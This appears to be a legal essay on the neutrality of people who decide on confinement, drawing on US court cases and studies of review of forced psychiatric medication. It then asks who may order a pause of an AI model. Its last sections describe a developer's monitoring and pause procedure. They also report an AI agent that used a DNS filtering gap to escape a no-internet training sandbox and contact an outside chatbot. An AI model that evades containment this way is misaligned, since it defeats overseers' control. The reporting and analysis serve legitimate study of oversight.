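In January 1975, inmate William Lowe died in the hospital of the federal prison at Terre Haute, Indiana, and other prisoners stopped work in protest. Two inmates, David Saxner and Alfred Cain, had been collecting information about his death and passing it to journalists and members of Congress. The prison charged both men with encouraging the stoppage. An associate warden, a correctional supervisor and the head of case management heard the charges. At Saxner's hearing they called neither the officer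 who charged him nor the one who investigated, and they refused to let him call other inmates. They found both men guilty, including of uncharged offences, and took away 84 days of Saxner's credit towards early release and 96 days of Cain's.

The warden restored the credits and released the men from segregation after about five weeks, and a regional director later cleared their records. Saxner and Cain sued the committee members, and a jury found that the members had violated due process. The members argued that they had acted as judges and so had a judge's absolute immunity from damages.

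The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this, six to three. Justice Blackmun wrote that to call the members independent would be "to ignore reality". They were direct subordinates of the warden who reviewed their decisions, and they worked alongside the employee who had brought the charge. They often had to choose between that employee's word and a prisoner's. They were therefore under "obvious pressure" to side with the institution. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought these officials had a stronger claim to immunity than an administrative law judge, because conditions in a prison are volatile and they had to decide quickly.

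*Cleavinger* does not overrule *Wolff*, so a committee can be impartial enough to lengthen someone's imprisonment even though its members are not independent enough to earn a judge's immunity. The two rulings are legally consistent, because due process sets a minimum and absolute immunity is reserved for officials who far exceed it. But the committee faces the same pressures Blackmun described whichever issue the court is deciding.

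In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the decision-maker was even closer to the confining party. The government was holding Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, as an enemy combatant. Schultz and Vile recount that the appeals court had been willing to defer to the government's claim that it needed to keep him. Justice O'Connor, writing for four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, concluded that he must have a meaningful chance to contest the facts before a neutral decision-maker. Two more justices joined them on this point so that the Court could send the case back with clear instructions.

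The government had suggested that Hamdi could have contested his status during his interrogations. O'Connor replied that questioning by a captor hardly counted as adequate factfinding by a neutral decision-maker. But she suggested that a properly constituted military tribunal might be acceptable. The decision-maker could therefore belong to the captor's own armed forces but could not simply be the interrogator.

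A psychiatric interview can look uncomfortably like Hamdi's interrogation, since the patient answers questions from an employee of the institution, who then decides whether to hold him. But the doctor in *Parham* had not yet taken a position and was supposed to act in the child's interest, while Hamdi's interrogators worked for the government that had already classified him as an enemy combatant. The difference is smaller when a child has been in the hospital for a year and the interviewer must decide whether its staff were right to keep him.

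### The dispute in *Harper*

In *Washington v. Harper*, the justices disagreed about whether a prisoner must prove that the panel was biased or can object to the way the prison set it up. The majority required evidence of bias and saw none. It noted that the trial court had found that Harper's care met the standard of a reasonably prudent psychiatrist. Harper and his supporters pointed to prisons and hospitals that had used antipsychotic drugs to control people. The majority replied, as the Court had in *Parham*, that abuses elsewhere did not prove abuse in this case. Blackmun, who had written the opinion in *Cleavinger*, and O'Connor both joined the majority.

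Justice Stevens argued in dissent that the committee's structure made it biased. Its members reviewed the decisions of colleagues who regularly reviewed theirs. Stevens quoted the American Psychological Association's description of the resulting pressure: "If you support my orders, I'll support yours". He also described the members as wearing "two hats", because as regular staff they had to consider both a disturbed prisoner's health and the easiest way to control him.

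He found signs of this in Harper's file. A security attendant made the first recorded request for forced medication after Harper tried to pull the attendant's hand through a food slot, and described Harper as a threat to the institution's security. Five days later Harper's psychiatrist, Dr. Petrich, recommended forced medication and cited the incident. Around the same time Petrich added another drug, noting that it should sedate Harper at night and spare others from supervising him so closely. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a prisoner who attacks staff may also be ill, and sedation may have both treated Harper and made him easier to supervise.

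Petrich's part in the approvals is more troubling. On 23 November 1982 a committee that included another psychiatrist, Dr. Loeken, approved seven days of medication. Petrich then replaced Loeken on the committee, and on 8 December he and the other two members approved long-term treatment. He was therefore voting on treatment he had recommended. He prescribed more medication for Harper that day and throughout the following year. After Loeken became Harper's main doctor, Petrich sat on three of the committees that reviewed the medication every 180 days.

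The majority and the dissent disagree about what the policy required. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion describes the committee that met after seven days as including a "nontreating psychiatrist". Justice Stevens wrote in dissent that the ban on treating staff covered only the first committee, and he cited the records of Petrich's votes. A later version of the policy barred current treating staff from the long-term committee, which suggests that the earlier version had allowed them, as Stevens said.

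Stevens found the other safeguards weak too. Six people served as Harper's advisers at different hearings. The first asked three questions, and the other five never spoke. Those five apparently all worked at the Center, and one of them later sat on a committee that renewed the medication. Within the prison system, Harper could appeal only to the Center's own Superintendent.

The two sides also disagreed about whether outsiders would decide differently. Kennedy cited an Oregon study in which an independent doctor agreed with forced medication in 95% of cases, and an Ohio study in which an outside psychiatrist agreed with the hospital's internal reviewer every time. In contrast, the Ohio internal reviewer had approved only 75% of requests, and an internal panel in Minnesota had approved 67%. The Ohio study does not show that outsiders simply defer to the treating doctor, because the outside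 psychiatrist was agreeing with a reviewer who had turned down a quarter of the requests.

Stevens cited New Jersey, where outside psychiatrists stopped or reduced 59% of dosages in 1980. After the state moved to internal review, the figure fell to 2.5%. These figures come from a brief by the state's public advocate, which supported Harper, and other changes at the time may have contributed to the drop. Stevens himself warned that approval rates have limited value, because doctors adjust their requests to what a reviewer will accept.

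Stevens saw the choice as one "between decisionmakers who are biased and those who are not", rather than between doctors and judges. He thought that impartial professionals from outside the prison might satisfy the Constitution, although he would have upheld the Washington court's order for a judicial hearing. He distinguished *Parham* and *Vitek* by arguing that the staff in those cases had to decide what treatment the patient needed, without considering the institution's separate interests. This distinction holds for *Parham* but is doubtful for *Vitek*, where the prison had an obvious reason to move Larry Jones after he set his mattress on fire in solitary confinement.

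Stevens has the stronger argument about Petrich. Barring a doctor from voting on his own recommendation imposes very little burden, and the reasons behind *Morrissey* apply to him directly. A prisoner would also struggle to produce the evidence the majority demanded, because colleagues who defer to each other rarely record that they do, and the record of one man's hearings cannot show a pattern. But Stevens's wider objection would disqualify almost any panel of regular staff, including many the Court had already accepted in prison discipline. The majority had a reason to avoid that result, but it could have done so and still excluded Petrich.

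### Expertise as a shared bias

Even an outside psychiatrist may agree with the treating doctor because they had the same training. Berger sees this bias in expertise itself, and more training does not remove it because training creates it. Psychiatrists who disagree bitterly may still share assumptions that an outsider would question, such as the value of medicating patients in public hospitals.

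The law does not treat this as a lack of neutrality. Judges may sit despite strong views on crime or product liability, as long as they have nothing against the particular defendant, and the law treats psychiatrists the same way. Berger accepts that result but thinks it leaves a gap, so he wants a non-specialist to make many of these decisions. He does not think later judicial review is enough, because few patients will bear the time and expense, and a judge who reads a written record cannot question the expert. He also suggests that the non-specialist should not hear only mental health cases for long, presumably because that person would start to think like the experts.

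Under Berger's remedy, a non-specialist can reject a bad assumption but can also reject a sound one that offends common sense, and his argument does not remove that risk. Berger finds forced medication a hard case. An independent psychiatrist could correct the trouble in state hospitals if it comes from doctors who ignore their profession's standards, but if the standards themselves are the cause, only someone outside the profession is likely to correct it.

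### The federal quarantine rule

Federal quarantine rules require a modest degree of independence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does not need a judge's prior approval to confine a person who may spread certain diseases. Under eCFR's *Mandatory reassessment of a Federal order for quarantine, isolation, or conditional release*, the agency's director must reconsider the need for the order within 72 hours after it is served, and the official who issued it may not take part in that decision.

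The confined person can then ask for a medical review. The reviewer must be a medical professional and may be an agency employee, but the CDC explains that the reviewer cannot be the person who authorized the order, and that the agency may appoint an outsider. The confined person may bring a lawyer, doctor or relative to submit evidence. According to the eCFR, people who cannot afford help can have representatives at public expense, and the official who issued the order cannot choose those representatives. This rule addresses a weakness Stevens saw in *Harper*, where the prison appointed the prisoner's adviser.

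The rule closely follows *Morrissey* in allowing a colleague of the person who wrote the order, but not that person, to review it. It does little to protect the reviewer from pressure by superiors, because the reviewer is an agency employee who may have to tell the director that the agency has confined someone unnecessarily. The reviewer also cannot release anyone and instead reports to the director, who decides whether to continue, change or cancel the order.

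A reviewer who can only advise would not be enough as the only check. *Parham* required a factfinder who could refuse to admit a child, and in *X v. United Kingdom* the European Court of Human Rights found England's tribunals inadequate because they could only advise a minister. The quarantine rule is easier to defend because someone other than the original official makes the final decision, the confined person can still petition for habeas corpus, and the confinement usually lasts days or weeks. For a longer confinement, a purely advisory reviewer would be a serious defect.

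### A checklist for any decision-maker

The same questions apply to a hospital doctor, a prison committee or an engineer with authority to pause an AI. The right-hand column gives the position under American due process law, except where it names a critic.

| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the decision-maker's pay, business or budget depend on the result? | Disqualified if the stake is substantial, without proof that it changed the decision |
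| Has the affected person abused or attacked the decision-maker? | May be disqualified, depending on how personal the conflict has become |
| Did the decision-maker make the decision now under review? | Disqualified, but a colleague may take over |
| Did the decision-maker investigate the case or bring the charge? | Usually allowed in an agency, unless the facts show prejudgement |
| Does the decision-maker work for the confining party? | Allowed, if he or she is free to disagree with it |
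| Do the decision-maker and the staff under review judge each other's work? | Allowed in *Harper* without evidence of actual bias; Stevens would disqualify |
| Is the decision-maker also responsible for the institution's security or convenience? | Allowed in *Harper* without evidence of actual bias; Stevens would disqualify |
| Can the decision-maker only recommend refusal or release? | Not enough alone; someone suitably neutral must have the power to order it |
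| Do all the decision-makers share one profession's training? | Allowed; Berger would often give the decision to a non-specialist |

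## What is known about how clinicians and judges decide

In *Parham*, the U.S. Supreme Court supported its doubts about commitment hearings by citing researchers who had timed them. Miller and Schwartz (1966) found that hearings before county commissions that sent people to a state mental hospital lasted an average of 3.8 minutes. Scheff (1964) found an average of 9.2 minutes in a Midwestern state. Albers and Pasewark (1974) also reported an average of 9.2 minutes, for 21 hearings out of 300 consecutive cases.

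Hearings this short can hardly have tested the doctors' evidence. But they all took place before the Court required clear and convincing evidence for commitment, and the two earliest studies also predate *Specht*. The studies show that some courts held poor hearings, but they do not show that better hearings would be pointless or measure how many of the commitments were wrong. Better evidence comes from states that moved decisions about forced medication from doctors to judges in the 1980s.

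### When judges took over from doctors

In June 1986, New York's highest court decided *Rivers v. Katz*, which changed who could approve medicating a committed patient who refused treatment. Before then, the treating psychiatrist's request went to the head of the service, then the hospital's director, and finally a psychiatrist at a regional office. After *Rivers*, a judge had to find that the patient lacked the capacity to make a reasoned decision about the treatment.

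At Manhattan Psychiatric Center, a state hospital with about 1,200 beds, doctors decided 21 cases in 1985 and approved medication in 20. In the first year of the new procedure, judges also decided 21 cases and approved 18. Two of the three denials were due to paperwork mistakes, so the doctors and the judges each turned down one patient on clinical grounds. The average time from first evaluation to decision was 5.4 weeks under the doctors and 5.8 weeks under the judges. These samples are too small to reveal a modest difference. One of the three researchers who compared the two procedures had made the final decision in all the 1985 cases.

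The hearings lasted 30 to 45 minutes and had effects that the approval rate does not measure. No patient had submitted a statement in 1985, but 15 came to court under the new procedure and eight testified. The one patient who won on clinical grounds had explained coherently why they did not want the drugs. Another objected to haloperidol because it had caused side effects before, and the judge ordered the doctor's second choice instead. Judges approved treatment for 3.7 months on average, compared with 6.8 months when doctors decided.

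In other ways the patients lost protection. Under the old system an independent psychiatrist reviewed every case, but an independent psychiatrist attended only two of the 21 court hearings. The patients' lawyers never argued that a client had the capacity to decide, although the judge had to consider capacity first. In 1985 the hospital made only one request to medicate a patient whose illness had caused neither danger nor severe deterioration, and the reviewers denied it. After *Rivers*, judges approved five of six such requests, probably because the legal test now depended on capacity instead of danger. New York changed the standard and the decision-maker at the same time, so nobody can attribute the difference to the judges alone.

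Other hospitals reported longer delays. Ciccone, Tokoli and colleagues (1990) found that after *Rivers* fewer patients consistently refused treatment, but each refusal took longer to resolve. In Minnesota, *The Impact of Judicial Review of Patients' Refusal to Accept Antipsychotic Medications* (1991) compared 31 patients whose refusals went only to an internal panel with 37 whose refusals went to the panel and then a court. The panel and the court almost always agreed, but patients waited an average of 80 days for the court, and emergencies on the treatment unit increased significantly before treatment began. The study concluded that judicial review had no advantage over the panel.

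Wisconsin's Supreme Court gave committed patients a similar right to refuse treatment in December 1987. In *The Impact of the Right to Refuse Treatment in a Forensic Patient Population*, Miller, Bernstein and colleagues followed a 165-bed maximum-security hospital for the next six months. Courts overrode all 39 refusals they decided. At first many judges granted orders almost on request, and one did so over the telephone without informing the patient, the patient's lawyer or the district attorney. As the courts learned the rules, the average wait rose from about 23 days to 38.

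The hospital also used seclusion for 1,924 hours, compared with 322 in the same months of 1987. Miller and colleagues, who worked there, warned against blaming the increase entirely on refusals, because the hospital had started taking patients from another large county and had become more crowded.

The judges in this study never sided with a patient, but the new right to refuse medication still changed what happened to some patients. When staff told the 133 patients already on medication that they could refuse it, 39 did. Over the six months, the hospital treated 13 patients as competent to refuse, and eight of them went without drugs throughout. These eight would not appear in a count of court decisions, because the hospital apparently never asked a judge to override their refusals.

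### Reviewers inside and outside the hospital

The approval rates that the U.S. Supreme Court majority cited in *Harper* come from Bloom and colleagues (1984) in Oregon, Hickman, Resnick and Olson (1982) in Ohio, and Zito and colleagues (1984) in Minnesota. Justice Stevens's New Jersey figures come from the public advocate's brief. The table also includes the results from Manhattan and Wisconsin, and three earlier findings from hospitals for offenders, which Miller and colleagues summarize.

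| Place | Reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon, psychiatric hospital | Independent doctor | Agreed with forced medication in 95% of cases |
| Ohio | Internal reviewer | Approved 75% |
| Ohio | Outside psychiatrist | Upheld the internal reviewer in 100% |
| Minnesota, mental hospital | Internal panel | Approved 67% |
| New Jersey, 1980 | Outside psychiatrist | Stopped or reduced 59% of dosages |
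| New Jersey, later | Internal peer review | Stopped or reduced medication in 2.5% of cases |
| Oregon, forensic unit | Hospital director | Overrode every refusal |
| Ohio, forensic hospital | Hospital director | Overrode 55.1% of refusals; 30.7% of patients consented and 14.2% kept refusing |
| Massachusetts, forensic hospital | Court | Overrode 20 of 22 |
| Manhattan, 1985 | Psychiatrists | Approved 20 of 21 |
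| Manhattan, 1986–87 | Judges | Approved 18 of 21 |
| Wisconsin, forensic hospital, 1988 | Judges | Overrode all 39 |

Except in New Jersey, there is no sign that outside reviewers are stricter than staff. Internal reviewers approved between two-thirds and all of the requests, while judges and outside doctors approved between 86% and 100%. Two hospital directors, one in Oregon and one in Ohio, had much the same job but produced very different results. The local standard and the institution's habits probably matter more than whether the reviewer is an outsider.

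An outsider who approves a drug but halves the dose would count as agreeing with the doctor in most of these studies, but as intervening in the New Jersey figures. The two New Jersey percentages are also hard to compare with each other, because the first is a share of dosages and the second a share of cases, and one patient may take several drugs. Still, those differences alone seem unlikely to explain the gap between 59% and 2.5%.

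The way the outside psychiatrists worked may explain part of it. Brooks, in *The Constitutional Right to Refuse Antipsychotic Medications*, describes a procedure in which the state commissioner retained an independent psychiatrist, who first discussed the treatment with the patient's doctor. Most refusals ended in a negotiated settlement, and only the rest went to a hearing. Brooks favoured this system and thought treating doctors would accept it more readily than a court. It was also cheap, at about $10,000 for 105 hearings over two years, according to New Jersey's public advocate. New Jersey offers some evidence that independent experts can change how much medication patients receive, even if they rarely forbid it altogether.

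High approval rates are also common outside the United States. In England and New Zealand, an outside psychiatrist must review some compulsory treatment, and *Lessons from export to New Zealand of the second opinion appointed doctor scheme* found that these reviewers usually approve the treating doctor's plan. According to the study, psychiatrists have so much discretion that complete agreement would be improbable and would suggest rubber-stamping. New Zealand had no clear rule on whether the outside doctor's refusal was final, which may have weakened the safeguard.

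Independent committees in South Korea now review involuntary admissions about a month after they begin. *A Review of the Admission System for Mental Disorders in South Korea* reports that the committees discharged 573 of 36,096 patients (1.6%) between July 2018 and June 2019. The most common reason, in 19.2% of discharges, was that someone had used unlawful force to bring the patient in. A reviewer does not need psychiatric training to notice this, so even committees that discharge very few patients can catch errors that a doctor concentrating on the diagnosis might miss.

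In China, patients whom a court has found not criminally responsible for an offence can ask a higher court to reconsider an order for mandatory treatment. *Status of mandatory treatment of mentally ill offenders without criminal responsibility in China* found 114 such applications between 2013 and 2021. The higher courts rejected 108 and sent four back for a new decision, and the applicants withdrew the other two.

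### Prisoners sent to hospital, and prisoners missed

*Vitek* required a hearing so that prisons would not send people to mental hospitals without good reason. In *Vitek and Beyond*, Hartstone, Steadman and Monahan (1982) examined how prisons in Arizona, California, Iowa, Massachusetts, New York and Texas chose whom to transfer. They conducted 82 interviews with administrators, clinicians and security staff between October 1980 and January 1981.

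Treatment and custody staff were asked what kinds of problem led to a prisoner's transfer to a hospital. When the hospital belonged to the prison system, 13.1% of the answers from treatment staff and 19.3% of those from custody staff described violence or difficult behaviour without mentioning mental disorder. When a separate mental health department ran the hospital, the figures were 23.8% and 42.9%. The last figure is only six answers out of 14, but the pattern makes sense, because a warden who sends a troublesome prisoner to another department no longer has to deal with him.

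This suggests that a receiving hospital should have the power to refuse a transfer, since it has to deal with the consequences. But that check was available for only a minority of transfers, because about 88% of the roughly 4,900 transfers in the six states in 1980 stayed within the prison system. Hartstone and colleagues argue that *Vitek* should cover those transfers too, because most of the prison-run hospitals had treatment programmes and staffing much like those of secure civil hospitals.

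The staff worried more about mentally ill prisoners who never reached a hospital than about prisoners sent there unnecessarily. When asked about weaknesses in the selection process, they mentioned missed mental illness in 28.9% of their answers and the transfer of prisoners who were just hard to manage in 10.8%. Of those dealing with transfers inside the prison system, 46% thought too few prisoners were transferred and 8% thought too many. These are opinions, and some come from people who would have been glad to see difficult prisoners leave. But a *Vitek* hearing cannot catch a failure to transfer a prisoner who needs treatment, because the hearing takes place only after someone has proposed a transfer.

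### Money

Some briefs in *Parham* suggested that hospital administrators might feel pressure to admit children who did not need care. The U.S. Supreme Court found no evidence of this in Georgia, where the doctors were state employees. That conclusion is reasonable for a public hospital with limited beds and a fixed budget, but less reasonable for a private hospital that insurers pay for each day a patient stays.

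Lois Weithorn, a law professor and psychologist, reported in 1988 that adolescent admissions to private psychiatric hospitals had increased more than fourfold between 1980 and 1984, soon after *Parham*. She argued that many of these young people were troublesome rather than severely ill, and that insurance had made hospitals an attractive substitute for the juvenile justice system. The timing does not prove that *Parham* caused the increase, because the ruling concerned state hospitals and mostly left existing practice in place, and insurance coverage and the treatment of young offenders were also changing. But the increase is a reason to doubt that an examination by a hospital's own doctor is enough of a check when the hospital profits from admissions.

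Similar accusations have continued. In 2020 Universal Health Services, a large American hospital chain, and related companies agreed to pay $122 million to settle federal claims that, among other things, the chain's psychiatric hospitals had admitted patients who did not need inpatient care and had kept others longer than they should have. The company denied the allegations. Another chain, Acadia Healthcare, agreed to pay $19.85 million in 2024 over similar claims. Neither settlement established liability or showed how common the practice is. But the doctors had the same training as their colleagues in public hospitals, so if the allegations are true, expertise did not prevent the errors.

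### What an approval rate can show

Suppose a reviewer approves 95 of 100 requests for forced medication. If 95 were justified, the reviewer may have made no mistakes. If only 70 were justified, the reviewer wrongly approved at least 25. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot measure accuracy unless someone knows independently which requests were justified.

Hospitals also choose which cases a reviewer sees. In one year after *Rivers*, New York's inpatient facilities asked for court review in 473 cases, about 1% of the total. At the Massachusetts hospital where courts overrode 20 of 22 refusals, staff had decided not to challenge most refusals because of the time it would take. Judges who approve nearly every request may be seeing only the most obvious cases.

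Institutions also learn what a reviewer will accept, as Stevens warned in *Harper*. Hartstone and colleagues describe a South Carolina prison system in which the psychiatric unit told each prison why particular referrals were unsuitable. If a prison kept sending unsuitable prisoners, the unit threatened to refuse its other referrals. Admitting clinicians then judged only 6% of transfers inappropriate. The low figure suggests that the threat worked, so a high approval rate can result from a strict reviewer as well as a lenient one. The figure does not cover any sick prisoners whom the prisons had stopped referring.

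It is difficult to judge decisions by what happens to patients afterwards. One study in New York City compared 51 patients who had received medication against their will with 51 who had accepted it. It found no difference in rates of discharge or rehospitalization, and half of each group remained in institutions throughout. But both groups took the drugs, so the comparison cannot show what would have happened if the reviewers had respected the refusals. Even a study that did show this would not settle whether a modest improvement in symptoms justifies overriding a competent person's wishes.

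Comparing two reviewers on the same cases is more informative. If a panel and a court agree in 97 of 100 cases, their error rates can differ by at most three percentage points, whatever the right answers are. The near-unanimous agreement in Minnesota is therefore good evidence that the court corrected few of the panel's mistakes, if the panel made any. In terms of the *Mathews* test, p₀ and p₁ were close, as the Supreme Court had assumed in *Parham*. But they could be close because both were low or because judges repeated the doctors' errors. The comparison also leaves out any effect the prospect of a hearing has on the cases a hospital brings.

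The evidence supports a limited version of the argument for expertise. When the dispute is about which drug to give or whether it will help, judges rarely depart from the doctors' advice, and replacing the doctor with a judge seems to add more delay than accuracy. This does not show that an expert's decision needs no check. New Jersey's experience suggests that a second expert who is independent and can negotiate over the treatment can make a difference, although that evidence comes from an advocate and nobody seems to have tested it with a controlled comparison.

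Experienced reviewers can also disagree sharply about whether to use compulsion at all. *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa* asked 77 members of Japan's mental health review boards about the same hypothetical 15-year-old refusing treatment. If the family consented to treatment, 96% thought at least one form of involuntary hospitalization was justified. If the family objected, 44% thought only the form called compulsory hospitalization was justified, and another 44% thought no form was. The patient's illness was the same in both versions, so the members disagreed about how much weight to give the family's wishes or about what the law allowed.

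## Experts at the developer: may a company's own staff order a pause?

A company may generally stop its own AI model today without a hearing, a judge or an independent expert. The due process clauses bind government, the model has no rights, and the company owns the weights. Contracts and regulations may still limit the company. For example, a customer who had paid for uninterrupted service could sue for breach without having to argue about whether the engineer who stopped the model was neutral.

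The answer changes if the engineer's decision counts as the government's. Most of the useful law on this comes from cases about private doctors.

### When a private decision counts as the government's

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Parham*, Justice Brennan agreed with the majority that committing a child to a state hospital involves state action. Justice Stewart disagreed, writing separately that "not every loss of liberty is governmental deprivation of liberty". An adult who signs herself into a state hospital cannot complain that the state has taken her liberty. Stewart thought a child whose parents sign was in the same position, because the law presumes that the child cannot make the decision and that the parents act in the child's best interests. He compared the admission to major surgery, which parents may choose for a child even in a state hospital.

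Stewart's argument is hard to accept in the case of J.R., whose guardian was the state. It is stronger when nobody involved works for the government, as when a company's engineers stop a model on the company's own computers. The law does not presume that a developer acts in its model's best interests, but that matters only if the law recognizes that the model has interests.

Three years after *Parham*, in *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Court considered transfers of patients from private nursing homes in New York. Committees of doctors had decided that William Yaretsky and other patients needed less intensive care and should move to cheaper facilities. The patients wanted notice and a hearing. New York licensed the homes and paid the medical expenses of more than 90% of their patients, and regulations required the committees' reviews. The Court nevertheless held, by seven votes to two, that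 the transfers were not state action. A government is responsible for a private decision only if it coerces the decision or encourages it so strongly that the choice counts as the government's. New York had left each transfer to doctors, who applied their profession's standards.

The result was different in *West v. Atkins* (1988). Quincy West, a prisoner in North Carolina, tore his Achilles tendon and sued over the care he received from Samuel Atkins, a private surgeon who ran clinics at a prison hospital under a part-time contract. The Court held that Atkins had acted for the state. His role in the prison system mattered more than the terms of his employment, because the state owed West medical care and had prevented him from finding another doctor.

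Private psychiatrists who commit patients fall between these cases, and the federal appeals courts have disagreed about them. In *Spencer v. Lee* (1989), the Seventh Circuit held that a private doctor and hospital in Illinois were not state actors when they confined a man against his will. Judge Posner compared this power to a citizen's arrest, which the law permits without making the citizen a police officer. He added that private commitment had a long history, so it was not a function that only governments perform. He also noted that a patient could still sue for false imprisonment or malpractice. The First Circuit reached the same result in *Rockwell v. Cape Cod Hospital* (1994), partly because the Massachusetts statute allowed doctors to commit a patient but did not require them to.

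In *Jensen v. Lane County* (2000), the Ninth Circuit held that a private psychiatrist in Oregon was a state actor. The police had taken Jensen into custody, and the psychiatrist, whose practice had a contract with the county, worked with county staff to evaluate and detain him. The psychiatrist therefore worked inside a public system, much as Atkins did, so the courts disagree less than they appear to. But they do differ over how much it matters that a doctor can confine someone only because a statute permits it.

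That last point makes the developer's position easier to defend than the Illinois doctor's. A doctor who locked up an unwilling patient without a statute allowing it would usually be committing a legal wrong. An engineer needs only her employer's permission to stop a program the employer owns. *West* would matter if a government hired her to decide whether other companies' models should run.

### A law that required in-house experts to order pauses

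Suppose a legislature required every large developer to employ a safety officer and to stop any model that the officer found too dangerous. Whether the officer's decisions would count as the government's depends on how much the statute left for the officer and the company to decide.

*Blum* suggests that each pause would remain a private decision if the law required only that the company have such an officer and a written policy. California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, comes close to this. It makes large developers publish a safety framework and lets the state seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, but it does not set a danger level at which a model must stop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for that law, mainly covers released models, but it also covers some internal use, where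 the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

The answer would be different if a statute set the conditions for a pause. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required private railroads to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches applied because railroads that followed the rules were acting under government compulsion. It held that the limits also applied to some tests the rules allowed but did not require, because the government had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. By that reasoning, if a rule required a company to halt any model that scored above a set level on a hacking test, the halt would be the government's act even though a company employee carried it out.

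The company could then demand due process, but probably not a hearing on the rule itself. Under *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Constitution does not generally require individual hearings before a government adopts a rule that applies to many people. The company would have a stronger claim to a hearing on whether its model had scored above the limit. If its own officer decided that question and management could overrule the officer, the company would have little basis for a due process claim until the state tried to punish it.

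The hardest case is a statute that forbids management to overrule the officer. The officer would then be using public power against her own employer, and the company could insist on a neutral decision-maker. But the usual problem of bias against the company would be reversed, because the company pays her salary and loses by the pause. It would hardly object to an officer who was too lenient.

Due process would be of little help to members of the public harmed by a model that a timid officer had failed to pause. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his son, but they left the boy at home, where his father injured his brain permanently. The Supreme Court held that the state's failure to protect him from his father did not violate due process. People harmed by the model would likewise have to rely on ordinary liability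 law or on the statute itself.

Officials can also coerce a company without passing any rule. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that a regulator may not use threats against insurers to punish an advocacy group for its speech. That was a First Amendment case, but under *Blum*, coercion is also enough to make a private decision the government's. If a regulator threatened a developer until it paused a model "voluntarily," due process would probably still apply, even though the company signed the order.

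### Private experts with power over other companies

Since few people understand the most advanced models, a legislature might prefer a panel of experts from several developers, with power to pause any of those developers' models. The Supreme Court objected to a similar arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the larger coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set hours and wages that would bind the rest of the industry. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they were regulating. Experts on an AI panel would have the same conflict, since voting to stop a rival's training run would help their own employers catch up.

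Private experts may advise, however. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court upheld a programme that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private non-profit company estimates how much money the programme needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set the charge that telecommunications companies pay. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, found that the Commission had not unlawfully delegated power to the company, because the Commission could revise the company's figures and made the final decision.

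A panel of AI experts could therefore recommend a pause to an agency that was free to reject the advice. It is less clear whether the panel could stop a model first and have the agency review the order afterwards. Before *Consumers' Research*, the appeals courts had split over a private horse-racing authority that could investigate and penalize people in the sport, subject to later review by the Federal Trade Commission. The Fifth Circuit thought this review came too late to keep the agency in charge of enforcement, while the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld the arrangement. The Fifth Circuit's concern applies fairly strongly to a pause, because a developer could lose weeks before the agency finished its review.

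### Who can order a halt now

OpenAI has published the most specific procedure. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of one). The detectors pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

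This reverses the burden of proof in civil commitment, where the state must justify the confinement. At OpenAI, the people who want the model to continue have to prove, in a short time, that continuing is safe. That is sensible if a wrongful pause leads only to lost money and delay, but it would be much harder to justify if the pause harmed someone with a liberty interest.

OpenAI does not say what happens if the teams disagree, including whether the safety team could order a pause over the research team's objection. The research team may include people whose own work would stop.

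More senior bodies handle larger decisions at OpenAI. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes the stages of research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, the advisory group only made recommendations. The chief executive or someone he chose made the final decision, which the board could reverse. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026.

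The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether the company had adequate safeguards for a model. Anthropic also promised internal procedures for pausing training and a way for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. It has since revised the policy. When OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That prediction does not settle who would decide whether to pause if it proved wrong.

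The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relied on committees. When a model came close to a dangerous capability, the company would draw up a response plan for approval by corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. The framework did not name an individual who could halt a run alone. Such committees are better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to stopping one that is already misbehaving.

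### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI's procedure had a serious test on 20 September 2026. An AI agent working on a training task in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. It used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If the alert had the highest priority, this was roughly five times the limit OpenAI had announced a month earlier.

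The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, until 1 October. During the pause it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking, 日本時事新聞 reports. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, and planned a fresh run instead. No rule required OpenAI to explain to anyone why it treated that model differently.

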